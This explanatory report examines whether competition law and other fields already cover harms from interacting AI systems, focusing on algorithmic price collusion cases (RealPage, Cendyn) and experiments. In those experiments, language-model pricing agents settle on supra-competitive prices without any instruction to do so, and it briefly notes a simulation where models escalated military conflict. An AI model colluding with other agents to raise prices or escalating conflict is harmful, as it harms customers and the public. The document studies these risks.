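# How far competition law, financial regulation and arms control already cover harms from interacting AI systems

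## What are AI interaction harms, and when is work on them neglected?

An AI interaction harm is a harm that arises from how two or more AI systems respond to each other. It can occur even when none of the systems is faulty. For example, two shops may each set prices with a program that earns as much as it can, as its owner intends. Customers of both shops may then pay more than they would if the programs competed hard, even though a test of either program alone would find nothing wrong.

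People disagree about whether such harms deserve more research money. Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, cite them as an ordinary, near-term reason to study conflict and cooperation between AI systems. Sceptics reply that competition authorities, market regulators and arms-control bodies were dealing with price-fixing, crashes and crises long before alignment researchers took an interest.

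*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) draws much the same boundary using the idea of emergence. It looks for behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce from the behaviour of its parts, and adds that the system can still produce a bad result when every part behaves well.

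In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull to the left. In simulated traffic, the two models together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment used conflicting rules by design, so the failure rate is weak evidence about real roads, but each model did follow the rules it had learned.

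Those two models had the same goal but interfered with each other, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. They expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict, where agents with different goals end up worse off than they had to be, and about collusion, where agents cooperate at someone else's expense. More capable agents may make both worse, because the agents' own goals conflict with the outcome people want.

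### The three standard cases

Pricing is the most common example. Sellers engage in tacit collusion when they keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to each other, without any agreement. Each learns that if it cuts its price, its rival will quickly do the same, so neither does. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, and an investigation cited by Hammond and colleagues found that the software raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

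In finance, the worry is a trading cascade, in which a price move triggers automated orders that push the price further in the same direction. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Regulators traced the trigger to one trader's algorithm. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that it was selling 75,000 futures contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule made the algorithm sell faster when other programs traded more.

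The military case concerns escalation, in which each side raises the level of force or risk in response to the other. If both sides take advice from AI systems, each system may respond to the other's precautions with more precautions, faster than commanders can follow. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents ran eight nations. All five language models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start.

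These cases are not equally strong evidence. Petrol buyers and shareholders lost real money, whereas the military result comes from a game. But the programs in the 2010 market were crude by present standards, so applying that evidence to modern AI agents requires further argument.

The debate also uses two terms, threat and commitment, that do not fit neatly within any of the three cases. A threat is a conditional promise to harm another party unless it complies, even though carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off too. A commitment binds an actor to a course of action, so that it cannot back out or would lose something by doing so, and it is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Both honest trade and extortion depend on credible commitments. A ransomware gang, for example, earns more if its victims trust it to restore their files once they have paid.

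### Where the case for funding came from

The argument for funding research on these problems is only a few years old. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues criticised AI research for focusing mostly on making individual systems smarter, and called for work on improving the ability of groups of people, machines or both to cooperate. They organised the field around four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. Their examples ranged from cars changing lanes in busy traffic to countries preparing for pandemics.

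That proposal does not depend on regulators having failed. Dafoe and colleagues called it "an independent bet" that researchers from several fields would get further by talking about cooperation directly. They also warned that the skills that let agents cooperate let them collude and coerce, which later appeals for funding tend not to mention. In the pricing case, the harm is that two systems cooperate too well, so a grant that makes AI systems better at cooperating would not obviously remedy it.

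Jesse Clifton wrote his research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to reduce "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. In its preface to the agenda, the group says that s-risks arising from conflict are among the most important, tractable and neglected, and it singles out strategic threats made by powerful AI systems or by people using them.

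That motive persuades only some people. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, commenting under the preface, thought the agenda made sense for someone whose ethics put preventing suffering far ahead of everything else. The reviewer expected other technical safety research to do more good under other ethical views, because an AI system that does not care about humans seemed a more likely failure and an easier one to work on. But the Center on Long-Term Risk has argued that making powerful AI systems more cooperative is valuable to anyone who wants to shape the long-run future, whatever they think of s-risks.

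A donor who is unmoved by s-risks, and perhaps by the long-run future too, needs another reason to fund this work. Harms in today's markets and militaries could be that reason, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* covers them prominently. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds this kind of research, published the report, which has more than forty authors, including Clifton. Hammond and colleagues aimed to ground each risk in real events or experiments where possible. They call the risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" and suggest that governments help fund research on them.

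The same authors want researchers to learn from how governments regulate financial markets, and to work with regulators in finance and cybersecurity, who already face risks from many interacting systems. This is sensible advice, but it also gives sceptics a reason to doubt that the work is neglected. If financial regulation offers useful lessons, regulators have presumably done some of the work already. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary from February 2025, also concedes that most of these dynamics had "not yet emerged".

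*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the subject is understudied. It reviewed 74 published lists and classifications of AI risks and found multi-agent risks in only 7% of them. That is a fair measure of what people who write about AI risk pay attention to, but it does not measure spending, and it would miss the work of competition lawyers who deal with cartels and have never written a taxonomy of AI risks.

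### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

When the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a problem important, tractable and neglected, it uses a framework that many donors in this area share. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of a careers guide for people who want to do good, gives a plain version under slightly different names. Scale is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Solvability is how easily one can make progress on it. Neglectedness is how few people and resources are already devoted to it.

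The three factors multiply, and one can see why by writing out the units. 80,000 Hours defined solvability in 2017 as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. In the more general form,

good done per extra unit = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra unit).

Multiplying the factors cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the marginal value, which is the good done by the next unit of money or labour. The last factor, neglectedness, is larger for smaller fields, since one more researcher increases a field of ten people by 10% and a field of a thousand by 0.1%.

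This reasoning assumes diminishing returns. People tend to do the easiest and most useful work first, which leaves harder problems for those who join later. 80,000 Hours thinks a logarithmic curve is the most plausible model. If total progress grows with the logarithm of resources R, each extra unit of resources adds progress in proportion to 1/R, so it makes about a tenth as much progress on a problem that already receives ten times the resources.

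Two of the exceptions in the guide's notes are relevant here. Returns can increase while fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue, because early workers make later ones more productive. And for a problem that needs solving only once, such as inventing a vaccine, the relevant quantity is the total ever spent on it, not this year's budget. Working out how to build a pricing agent that does not collude looks more like a one-time problem, whereas policing cartels is ongoing work.

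Neglectedness is also only a proxy for marginal value, used when nobody can estimate marginal value directly. It works only if the resources counted support roughly the same kind of work that additional resources would. Earlier work can even make further work more valuable. For example, a law that punishes firms when their software colludes gives them a reason to adopt safer designs that researchers develop.

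### The sceptical argument

With the framework in hand, the sceptic's reply needs three premises, and each depends on questions that have answers.

1. The near-term case for funding alignment research on interaction rests on harms such as tacit collusion, trading cascades and military escalation. To test this, one has to ask what work remains on making AI systems resistant to threats and on designing their commitments. If the most valuable work lies there, the sceptic has rebutted some examples and left much of the case standing.
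2. Each of these harms already has an established field. Can competition law reach AI systems that raise prices without an agreement, and how strong is the evidence that they do? Do market safeguards contain cascades among AI traders? Does arms control address escalation between military AI systems? Somebody also has to say who watches over AI agents that deal with each other outside all three fields.
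3. Returns diminish, so what those fields already do lowers the value of the next unit. This turns on how far their spending and alignment spending buy the same thing.

These points imply that further spending on alignment achieves less against these harms than the near-term case suggests. Sceptics often want to make the stronger claim that it achieves little, which requires an estimate of how large the reduction is.

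### Four parts of coverage

Most of the dispute will be about the claim that each harm has a field, which is too vague to test as it stands. Splitting a field's coverage of a harm into four parts makes the claim easier to test. A field has authority if the law or a treaty lets somebody act on the harm, detection if they can tell when the harm is happening, and a remedy if they can then stop or undo it. The fourth part, design know-how, is knowledge of how to build AI systems that avoid the harm.

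Regulators can have the authority to investigate a harm but lack the data and tools to do it well, as the aftermath of the 2010 flash crash showed. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had clear authority to investigate the crash and spent five months doing so. In April 2015 the Department of Justice charged a futures trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, over the events of that day. The regulators may have missed him because they used the wrong data. Andrei Kirilenko, a co-author of their report, told Bloomberg that for the type of futures Sarao traded they had relied mainly on completed transactions, which leave out the thousands of allegedly deceptive orders at issue. The planned remedy for such gaps was a single system for monitoring trades, the Consolidated Audit Trail, but Fortune (2015) reported that it had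 still not been built five years after the crash.

Design know-how can be missing even where the other three parts work well. An exchange can stop a rapid price fall by halting trading, without anyone learning how to train a trading agent that would not have joined the selling. Alignment research mostly produces this kind of design knowledge. A regulator's budget therefore reduces the value of alignment funding to the extent that it pays for such knowledge or makes it unnecessary by stopping the harm another way.

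## Can competition law reach AI systems that raise prices without an agreement?

Competition law in the United States and Europe punishes sellers for coordinating their prices, but generally not for charging high prices alone. So when two pricing programs keep prices high, an authority's power to act depends on how those prices came about, and above all on whether the sellers have any connection beyond selling in the same market.

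### Why the law asks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, under which price-fixers can be imprisoned, covers any contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts read these words as requiring some kind of agreement. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated the usual descriptions of an agreement, including a "meeting of minds", in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). Competitors who agree on prices break the law "per se", so they cannot defend themselves by arguing that the agreement did no harm. Judges assess most other restraints under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

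Plaintiffs seldom have direct proof of an agreement, so courts let them rely on circumstantial evidence. Parallel price movements are not enough, because each seller may have reached the same price independently. Plaintiffs must also show "plus factors", and the Third Circuit names three: a motive to conspire, conduct against the seller's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The court acknowledges that the first two prove little in a market with few sellers, where tacit collusion could explain both.

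Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this rule in a 1962 article on the definition of agreement under the Sherman Act. If two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road keep their prices high by tacit collusion, a judge who wanted to forbid this would have to order an owner to ignore his rival's visible prices or tell him what to charge, and Turner thought courts were unfit to regulate prices. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers choose not to cut prices, and that penalties could change their choice. But in 2015 Posner, by then a judge, wrote the Seventh Circuit's opinion in a case about text-message prices, which held that tacit collusion does not violate Section 1.

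European law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", which the European Court of Justice described in *Dyestuffs* (1972) as firms knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms can break this rule without promising each other anything, for example if one tells a rival what it plans to charge and the rival takes this into account. But the court left firms free to adapt intelligently to what their rivals do in *Suiker Unie* (1975), and it held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only when nothing else plausibly explains them.

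Authorities use merger control against tacit collusion by blocking mergers that would leave too few sellers. Merger control doesn't help when a market already has few sellers and one of them installs better pricing software.

### Software that carries out a human cartel

Competition law clearly applies when people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring with other sellers to fix prices. He had written code that made pricing software follow their agreement. A year later the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, another poster seller, £163,371 for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other on Amazon's British site. Both used repricing software to keep to the deal.

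In both cases people made the agreement and the software only carried it out, so the sceptic is right that competition law already covers pricing algorithms used in this way.

### Competitors who share a pricing tool

Competition law is harder to apply when competitors buy the same pricing tool, called a common pricing algorithm, but never speak to each other. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel in which the software company is the hub, each seller that deals with it is a spoke, and an agreement among the sellers is the rim. American courts find no price-fixing conspiracy without that agreement.

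The best-known example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement that followed, RealPage took rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from competing landlords and used them to advise all of them. The department also objected that the software's recommendations would not fall below a floor derived from competitors' data but could rise above the matching ceiling.

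RealPage settled on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge signed off on the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. The terms are unusually specific about how to build the product:

- When the software produces a recommendation, it may use only the landlord's own private data and data available to the public, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
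- Its three existing models may not use geographic variables narrower than a state, and future models trained on private data may not go below the national level.
- Recommended prices must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling, and each landlord sets that percentage.
- RealPage may not pay or pressure landlords to accept its recommendations.

The decree lasts seven years, though the Department of Justice can end it after four. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months, and officials may inspect the code. The department describes the data limits as specific to the rental industry, so they are only a loose precedent for other markets.

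RealPage paid no damages under this settlement and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026, a Tennessee judge gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements with renters who had sued RealPage's landlord customers (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). Settlements leave open whether the conduct was illegal, a question that two cases about hotels address.

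### Two rulings on the same software

Both hotel cases concern pricing software sold by Cendyn. Guests in Las Vegas brought one case and guests in Atlantic City brought the other, and Caesars Entertainment was a defendant in both. In each case, the plaintiffs cited Cendyn's claim that hotels accept its recommendations 90% of the time, and hotels could override the software. The guests lost in Las Vegas but won, at least for now, in Atlantic City.

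In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 15 August 2025, the plaintiffs had abandoned their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves. They argued instead that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel, taken together, restrained trade because prices rose afterwards. They did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm with several hotel clients. Such a firm might tell all of them that guests will pay for a late check-out, and all might then charge for it, but each would still want to win customers from the others.

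The judges left two questions open in footnotes. They said their analysis "might change" if the software had shared confidential information among the hotels, and they did not decide what happens when a firm gives a third party binding control of its prices. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, still thought the ruling dangerous, arguing in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that it would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

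The Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged that each casino-hotel fed current, private prices and occupancy figures into Cendyn's system, knew that its competitors did the same, and received recommendations based on the whole pool. The Las Vegas case lacked these allegations. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit held that they, together with others, made an agreement plausible, and sent the case back to the lower court. The court borrowed an analogy from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

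The court also reasoned that casino hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. Yet between 2017 and 2019 the defendants' occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation except collusion. That goes too far, since their own account of concentrated markets implies that a casino may keep its rooms expensive without any agreement if it expects rivals to match every price cut. The pooled data are stronger evidence, because they are much harder to explain without collusion.

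Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict that could bring in the Supreme Court. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims survive if plaintiffs allege a pool of sensitive private data and fail if they cannot. The consensus reading fits the opinions better, given what the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped. Neither court has found that anyone fixed a price, and the Atlantic City plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

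The Department of Justice (2026) has a slightly broader theory. In a July 2026 filing about Willow Bridge, one of the landlords in the RealPage case, it argued that landlords who adopt the software agree with RealPage to align their prices and understand that this is the likely effect. Even this theory involves a common supplier with whom every landlord has signed a contract.

European law already has a precedent for such cases. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged the agencies using it about a 3% cap on online discounts. The European Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves, for example by objecting publicly.

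### Criminal liability

The Justice Department has also begun to threaten prosecution. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, the acting head of criminal enforcement in its Antitrust Division, gave a speech called *Old Crime, New Code* about where civil liability ends and criminal liability begins. *Remarks Provide DOJ Viewpoint on Algorithmic Collusion and Possible Criminal Liability* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that he said software "cannot launder collusion" and that a prosecution could follow on "the right record", which might include an understanding between competitors. *US DOJ enforcer says Antitrust Division thinking on AI pricing conspiracies* (MLex, 2026) reports that the division will keep looking at large language models that serve as the hub of a pricing arrangement.

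Glad was more careful in September. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that he described the Atlantic City decision as a private civil case at an early stage, whereas prosecutors must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. He advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. This advice is useful for a firm that shares a tool with its rivals, but a firm whose agent reads only public prices could follow it fully and still end up in tacit collusion.

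### What California and New York changed

Two states passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. The data need not be confidential. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs under California's antitrust statute no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action.

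New York's law covers only housing but is stricter there. It targets software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processing them, and recommending rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the advice of such software breaks the law, even without proof that the landlords conspired. RealPage sued the state in November 2025, arguing that the law restricts its freedom of speech.

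Neither law was written for agents that set prices separately. Two shops do not use a common algorithm in California's sense if they run different pricing programs. They might if they rent the same language model, but a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. New York's wording is more open to interpretation. A plaintiff could argue that a landlord's own agent that gathers advertised rents from the web is collecting them from other landlords. If a court accepted that reading, New York's law would cover an agent acting alone, but only for rents in that state.

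### Separate agents that learn to keep prices high

Sellers' agents might each learn from experience that price cuts are unprofitable, even if each seller trains or buys its own agent and the agents share no data or supplier. Experiments have produced this result in simulated markets, but how often it happens in real markets is disputed.

Very little here could establish the agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires. The sellers have made no contract with each other or with a common hub, such as Ohlhausen's hypothetical "Bob", who collects competitors' pricing plans and tells them what to charge. They have exchanged no assurances, and in a market with few sellers the remaining plus factors mostly describe what sellers who watch each other would do without an agreement. An owner who sees from the logs that the agent answers every price cut with a price war, and leaves it running,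 has still made that decision alone.

Agents built on language models complicate this, because they can write to each other. If two purchasing or sales agents settle on a price by exchanging messages, this looks much like two employees doing the same. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control, so the firm cannot escape liability by blaming the program. But the firm is liable only if there is an infringement, and an agent that merely observes its rivals' prices and responds is adapting intelligently, which *Suiker Unie* allows.

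The Commission has treated this as a gap. In 2020 it considered a new power to intervene in markets without finding an infringement, citing as one reason the risk of tacit collusion where algorithms make prices more transparent. It dropped the idea in favour of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms.

The CMA's prohibition on agreements and concerted practices has the same limit as Article 101. In a 2018 working paper on pricing algorithms, CMA economists thought that shared tools posed the most immediate risk and that collusion between independent programs was less certain. A 2021 CMA paper on how algorithms can harm consumers lists autonomous tacit collusion as a separate concern. Unlike the Commission, the CMA can also investigate a whole market under the Enterprise Act 2002 and, if some feature of the market harms competition, impose remedies without showing that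 anyone broke the law.

Its predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power against something close to tacit collusion in 2014. It concluded that the structure of the British cement market and the conduct of the largest producers made coordination easy. It required one producer, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a plant, restricted the publication of market data, and stopped suppliers from sending customers generic letters announcing price rises. The inquiry took two years, long enough for pricing agents to be retrained many times, but the case shows that a competition authority can act against coordination even when there is no agreement.

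### Proposals for closing the gap

The boldest proposal is to drop the agreement requirement and impose liability for outcomes. Louis Kaplow argued in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) that courts should ask whether sellers have succeeded in coordinating on high prices, since the harm is the same whether or not they talked. Critics answer that this would punish lawful parallel pricing. Prices also rise together when a shared cost rises, so a court would need to estimate the competitive price, which requires good evidence about costs and demand. Sellers could not easily tell in advance whether their prices were legal.

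Joseph Harrington proposed a narrower rule in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He would ban certain kinds of pricing algorithm, such as those that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. He argued that courts relied on evidence of agreement partly because they could not observe a manager's thinking, but they can run a program. An investigator could give the program a price history in which a rival cuts its price and see how it responds. But honest competitors also cut their prices when a rival does. The investigator would have to show that the program cut its price below the level that would maximize its current profit and later returned to the high price, which again requires a model of demand.

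A duty to test would put this work on the firms. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2017 that companies must build pricing algorithms so that they cannot collude. She did not explain how, and testing a program in isolation can miss behaviour that appears only when it interacts with a rival's. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) addresses part of this problem with a statistical audit of the data that a seller's algorithm collects while trading. An algorithm that prices well for its market conditions can keep enough data to pass, but one that has settled on collusive prices cannot. A regulator could require such records without accusing any firm of wrongdoing. It would still have to decide how much data is enough and what happens after a failed audit.

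The last group of proposals would stretch existing powers. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the FTC act against "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements. The FTC tried to use this power in the *Ethyl* case against four makers of petrol additives, whose separately adopted practices made it easy to keep prices uniform. An appeals court overturned its order in 1984, holding that without an agreement the FTC needed at least some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A firm that buys a profit-maximising agent has an obvious business reason, so *Ethyl* would be a serious obstacle. Market investigations on the British model avoid this obstacle, and Germany gave its cartel office a similar power in 2023.

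The complaint about punishing lawful conduct is strong against damages and prison sentences imposed for prices alone, but much weaker against orders that only govern future behaviour. Turner's worry about what a judge could tell the petrol station owner to do is also weaker when the owner uses software, because an order can limit how often the program changes prices or which data it reads. Legislators can set such limits too. From 2011 Austria allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but to cut them at any time, and nobody had to prove what a station owner intended to enforce the rule.

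### How much authority and remedy there is

Competition law already reaches cartels that use software. It also mostly reaches competitors who pool private data in a shared tool, although in the United States this rests on early rulings and settlements. US law does not reach separate AI agents that raise prices without an agreement, except under a possible reading of New York's rent law. In the EU, Article 101 does not reach them either, unless they communicate. In Britain, the CMA has the power to act against them, but using it would require a slow inquiry into an entire market.

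Treble damages, fines and prison are also available only once someone has proved an agreement. The RealPage decree goes further than a fine because it specifies which data the company's models may learn from and how its price limits must work. But it was written to stop landlords from using each other's confidential information. A landlord's software is still allowed to read every advertised rent in the city and respond to each change, which is enough for two independent agents to learn not to compete.

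## What do experiments and market data show about AI pricing agents?

Researchers test whether independent agents learn not to compete by putting several of them in a simulated market and letting them set prices hundreds of times. Most recent studies use versions of the same market, which makes their results easier to compare.

### The repeated pricing game

In each period, all sellers name a price at the same moment. Cheaper sellers attract more customers, and some customers buy nothing if prices are high. The sellers then see how they did and set new prices, but they cannot send each other messages. In the usual version each unit costs 1 to make, and a seller i that charges pᵢ sells

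qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ (1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)),

where the sum covers every seller and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what one owner of all the sellers would charge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates both for a market with four sellers. The competitive price is 1.33, which earns each seller 0.08 per period, and the monopoly price is 2.05, which earns each 0.20.

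If all four charge 2.05, one of them can cut its price to 1.50 and earn 0.34, while the others drop to 0.08. Suppose the others respond by charging the competitive price for ever. The undercutter then earns 0.34 once and 0.08 in every later period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a profit of 1 in the next period. Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting when

0.20/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ),

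which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. The most profitable undercut, to about 1.60, earns slightly more than 0.34 and raises the threshold to about 0.56.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same kind of threshold for two sellers and show that it rises with the price they are trying to sustain. A shop that changes its prices daily has a discount factor very close to 1, so it would easily exceed the threshold. But a market in which everyone charges 1.33 is also stable. The theory shows which outcomes sellers can sustain, but not which one a particular learning process will reach (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*), so experiments are needed to find that out.

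Researchers summarise the results with a collusion index:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

This measure equals 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit, so four sellers earning 0.14 each would score about 0.5. Some studies use prices instead of profits. The two versions can give very different results, because sellers who price above the monopoly level lose customers and profit. One of Lee's markets scored −0.15 on profit and 1.78 on price.

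### The first experiments

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello started the current debate in 2020 with an experiment on Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how much each price tends to earn in each situation. Two of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and then both returned to the high price.

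In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in the same two-seller market. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and let it keep notes from one period to the next. The agents soon settled on high prices, although nobody had told them to cooperate. When the researchers went back to points in finished runs and added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes, the agent charged more.

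### Markets with several different models

In those experiments both sellers used the same kind of agent, but real competitors may buy theirs from different vendors. Lee tested mixed markets using the cheapest models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each market had four sellers, and Lee ran eleven combinations of models 20 times each for 200 periods. Lee instructed the models to pursue long-run profit and did not mention undercutting or coordination. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for eight of the combinations. The index is based on profit, and a run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

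| Sellers in Lee's market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The results depended heavily on the choice of model. The GPT agents' prices drifted well above the monopoly price in 14 of 20 runs, so their negative score did not mean that customers benefited. Two GPT agents were also enough to keep almost any market from settling.

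Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the index and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini agents tended to end up with higher prices, probably because Gemini always opened at 3.00 and stopped cutting its price while the price was still high. None of the seven mixtures tested had a significant effect on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop in the market with one of each model is the most convincing, because it was almost the same size in two separate batches of runs.

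When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents kept the price up but gained less. They charged 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79. The six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. An authority that pursued the price leader would therefore be targeting the firm with the smaller gain.

### Which differences between agents break collusion

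Keppo and colleagues varied one difference between the agents at a time. They used an open DeepSeek reasoning model and ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. Two identical, patient agents settled on a price of about 1.80, 22% above the competitive price of 1.47 for two sellers.

- When one agent cared only about profit in the current period, prices were 10% above the competitive level.
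- When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, the gap shrank to 7%.
- When a Q-learning program replaced one of the agents, the pair never settled, and prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level.
- When one agent used a smaller version of the same model, prices stayed 21% above it, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

They conclude that collusion is fragile, but some of their own results suggest otherwise. They report prices only 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% with five, but they measure both against the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers are added. Measured against Lee's competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers, the gap is about 23%, and the same demand formula gives a gap of about 15% for five.

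The researchers also repeated part of the study with GPT-5-mini, running each condition five times. Differences in patience or data again lowered prices, but only to about 2.00 and 2.09, still above the monopoly price of 1.92. If newer models start from a higher price, differences that weaken collusion may still leave customers paying high prices.

Bichler and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash in several setups a firm might use. In the starting version, the model named a price every period after reading the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and prices ended near the monopoly level. Having the model give probabilities for a list of prices instead of naming one made little difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved their price-based index, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. A version that made both of these changes, used probabilities and updated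 only every 50 periods scored 0.13. Each result comes from five runs, which varied widely.

In a harsher market, where the cheapest seller wins every customer, buyers kept either 95% or 15% of the gains from trade, depending on setups of these two kinds. This result can help in designing an agent, but it doesn't yet show how to make one safe. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a fully informed agent with one that could not see its rival's price. The informed agent kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. It took 71% of the profit over the last 100 periods.

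Keppo and colleagues treat their result on data access as support for the RealPage settlement. The support is indirect, because their experiment hid a rival's past prices, whereas firms that follow the settlement can still give their agents every posted price.

### Evidence from petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from a 2024 journal article on German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, the source of the 28% rise in margins mentioned earlier. In local markets with two stations, margins rose when both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If the software had helped only by forecasting demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

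The economists inferred which stations used the software by looking for sudden changes in how a station set its prices, so they may have misclassified some. They also could not inspect the programs, so the study shows higher margins and a suggestive pattern but not the strategy behind them.

Prices can also be high even if no seller has learned to collude. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a faster rival will match the cut at once.

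German petrol stations were not using language models in 2017, so none of this is evidence about those models. Keppo and colleagues say firms started using them for pricing too recently for there to be much public data. Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares, but the announcement does not show what happens to prices when its rivals do the same.

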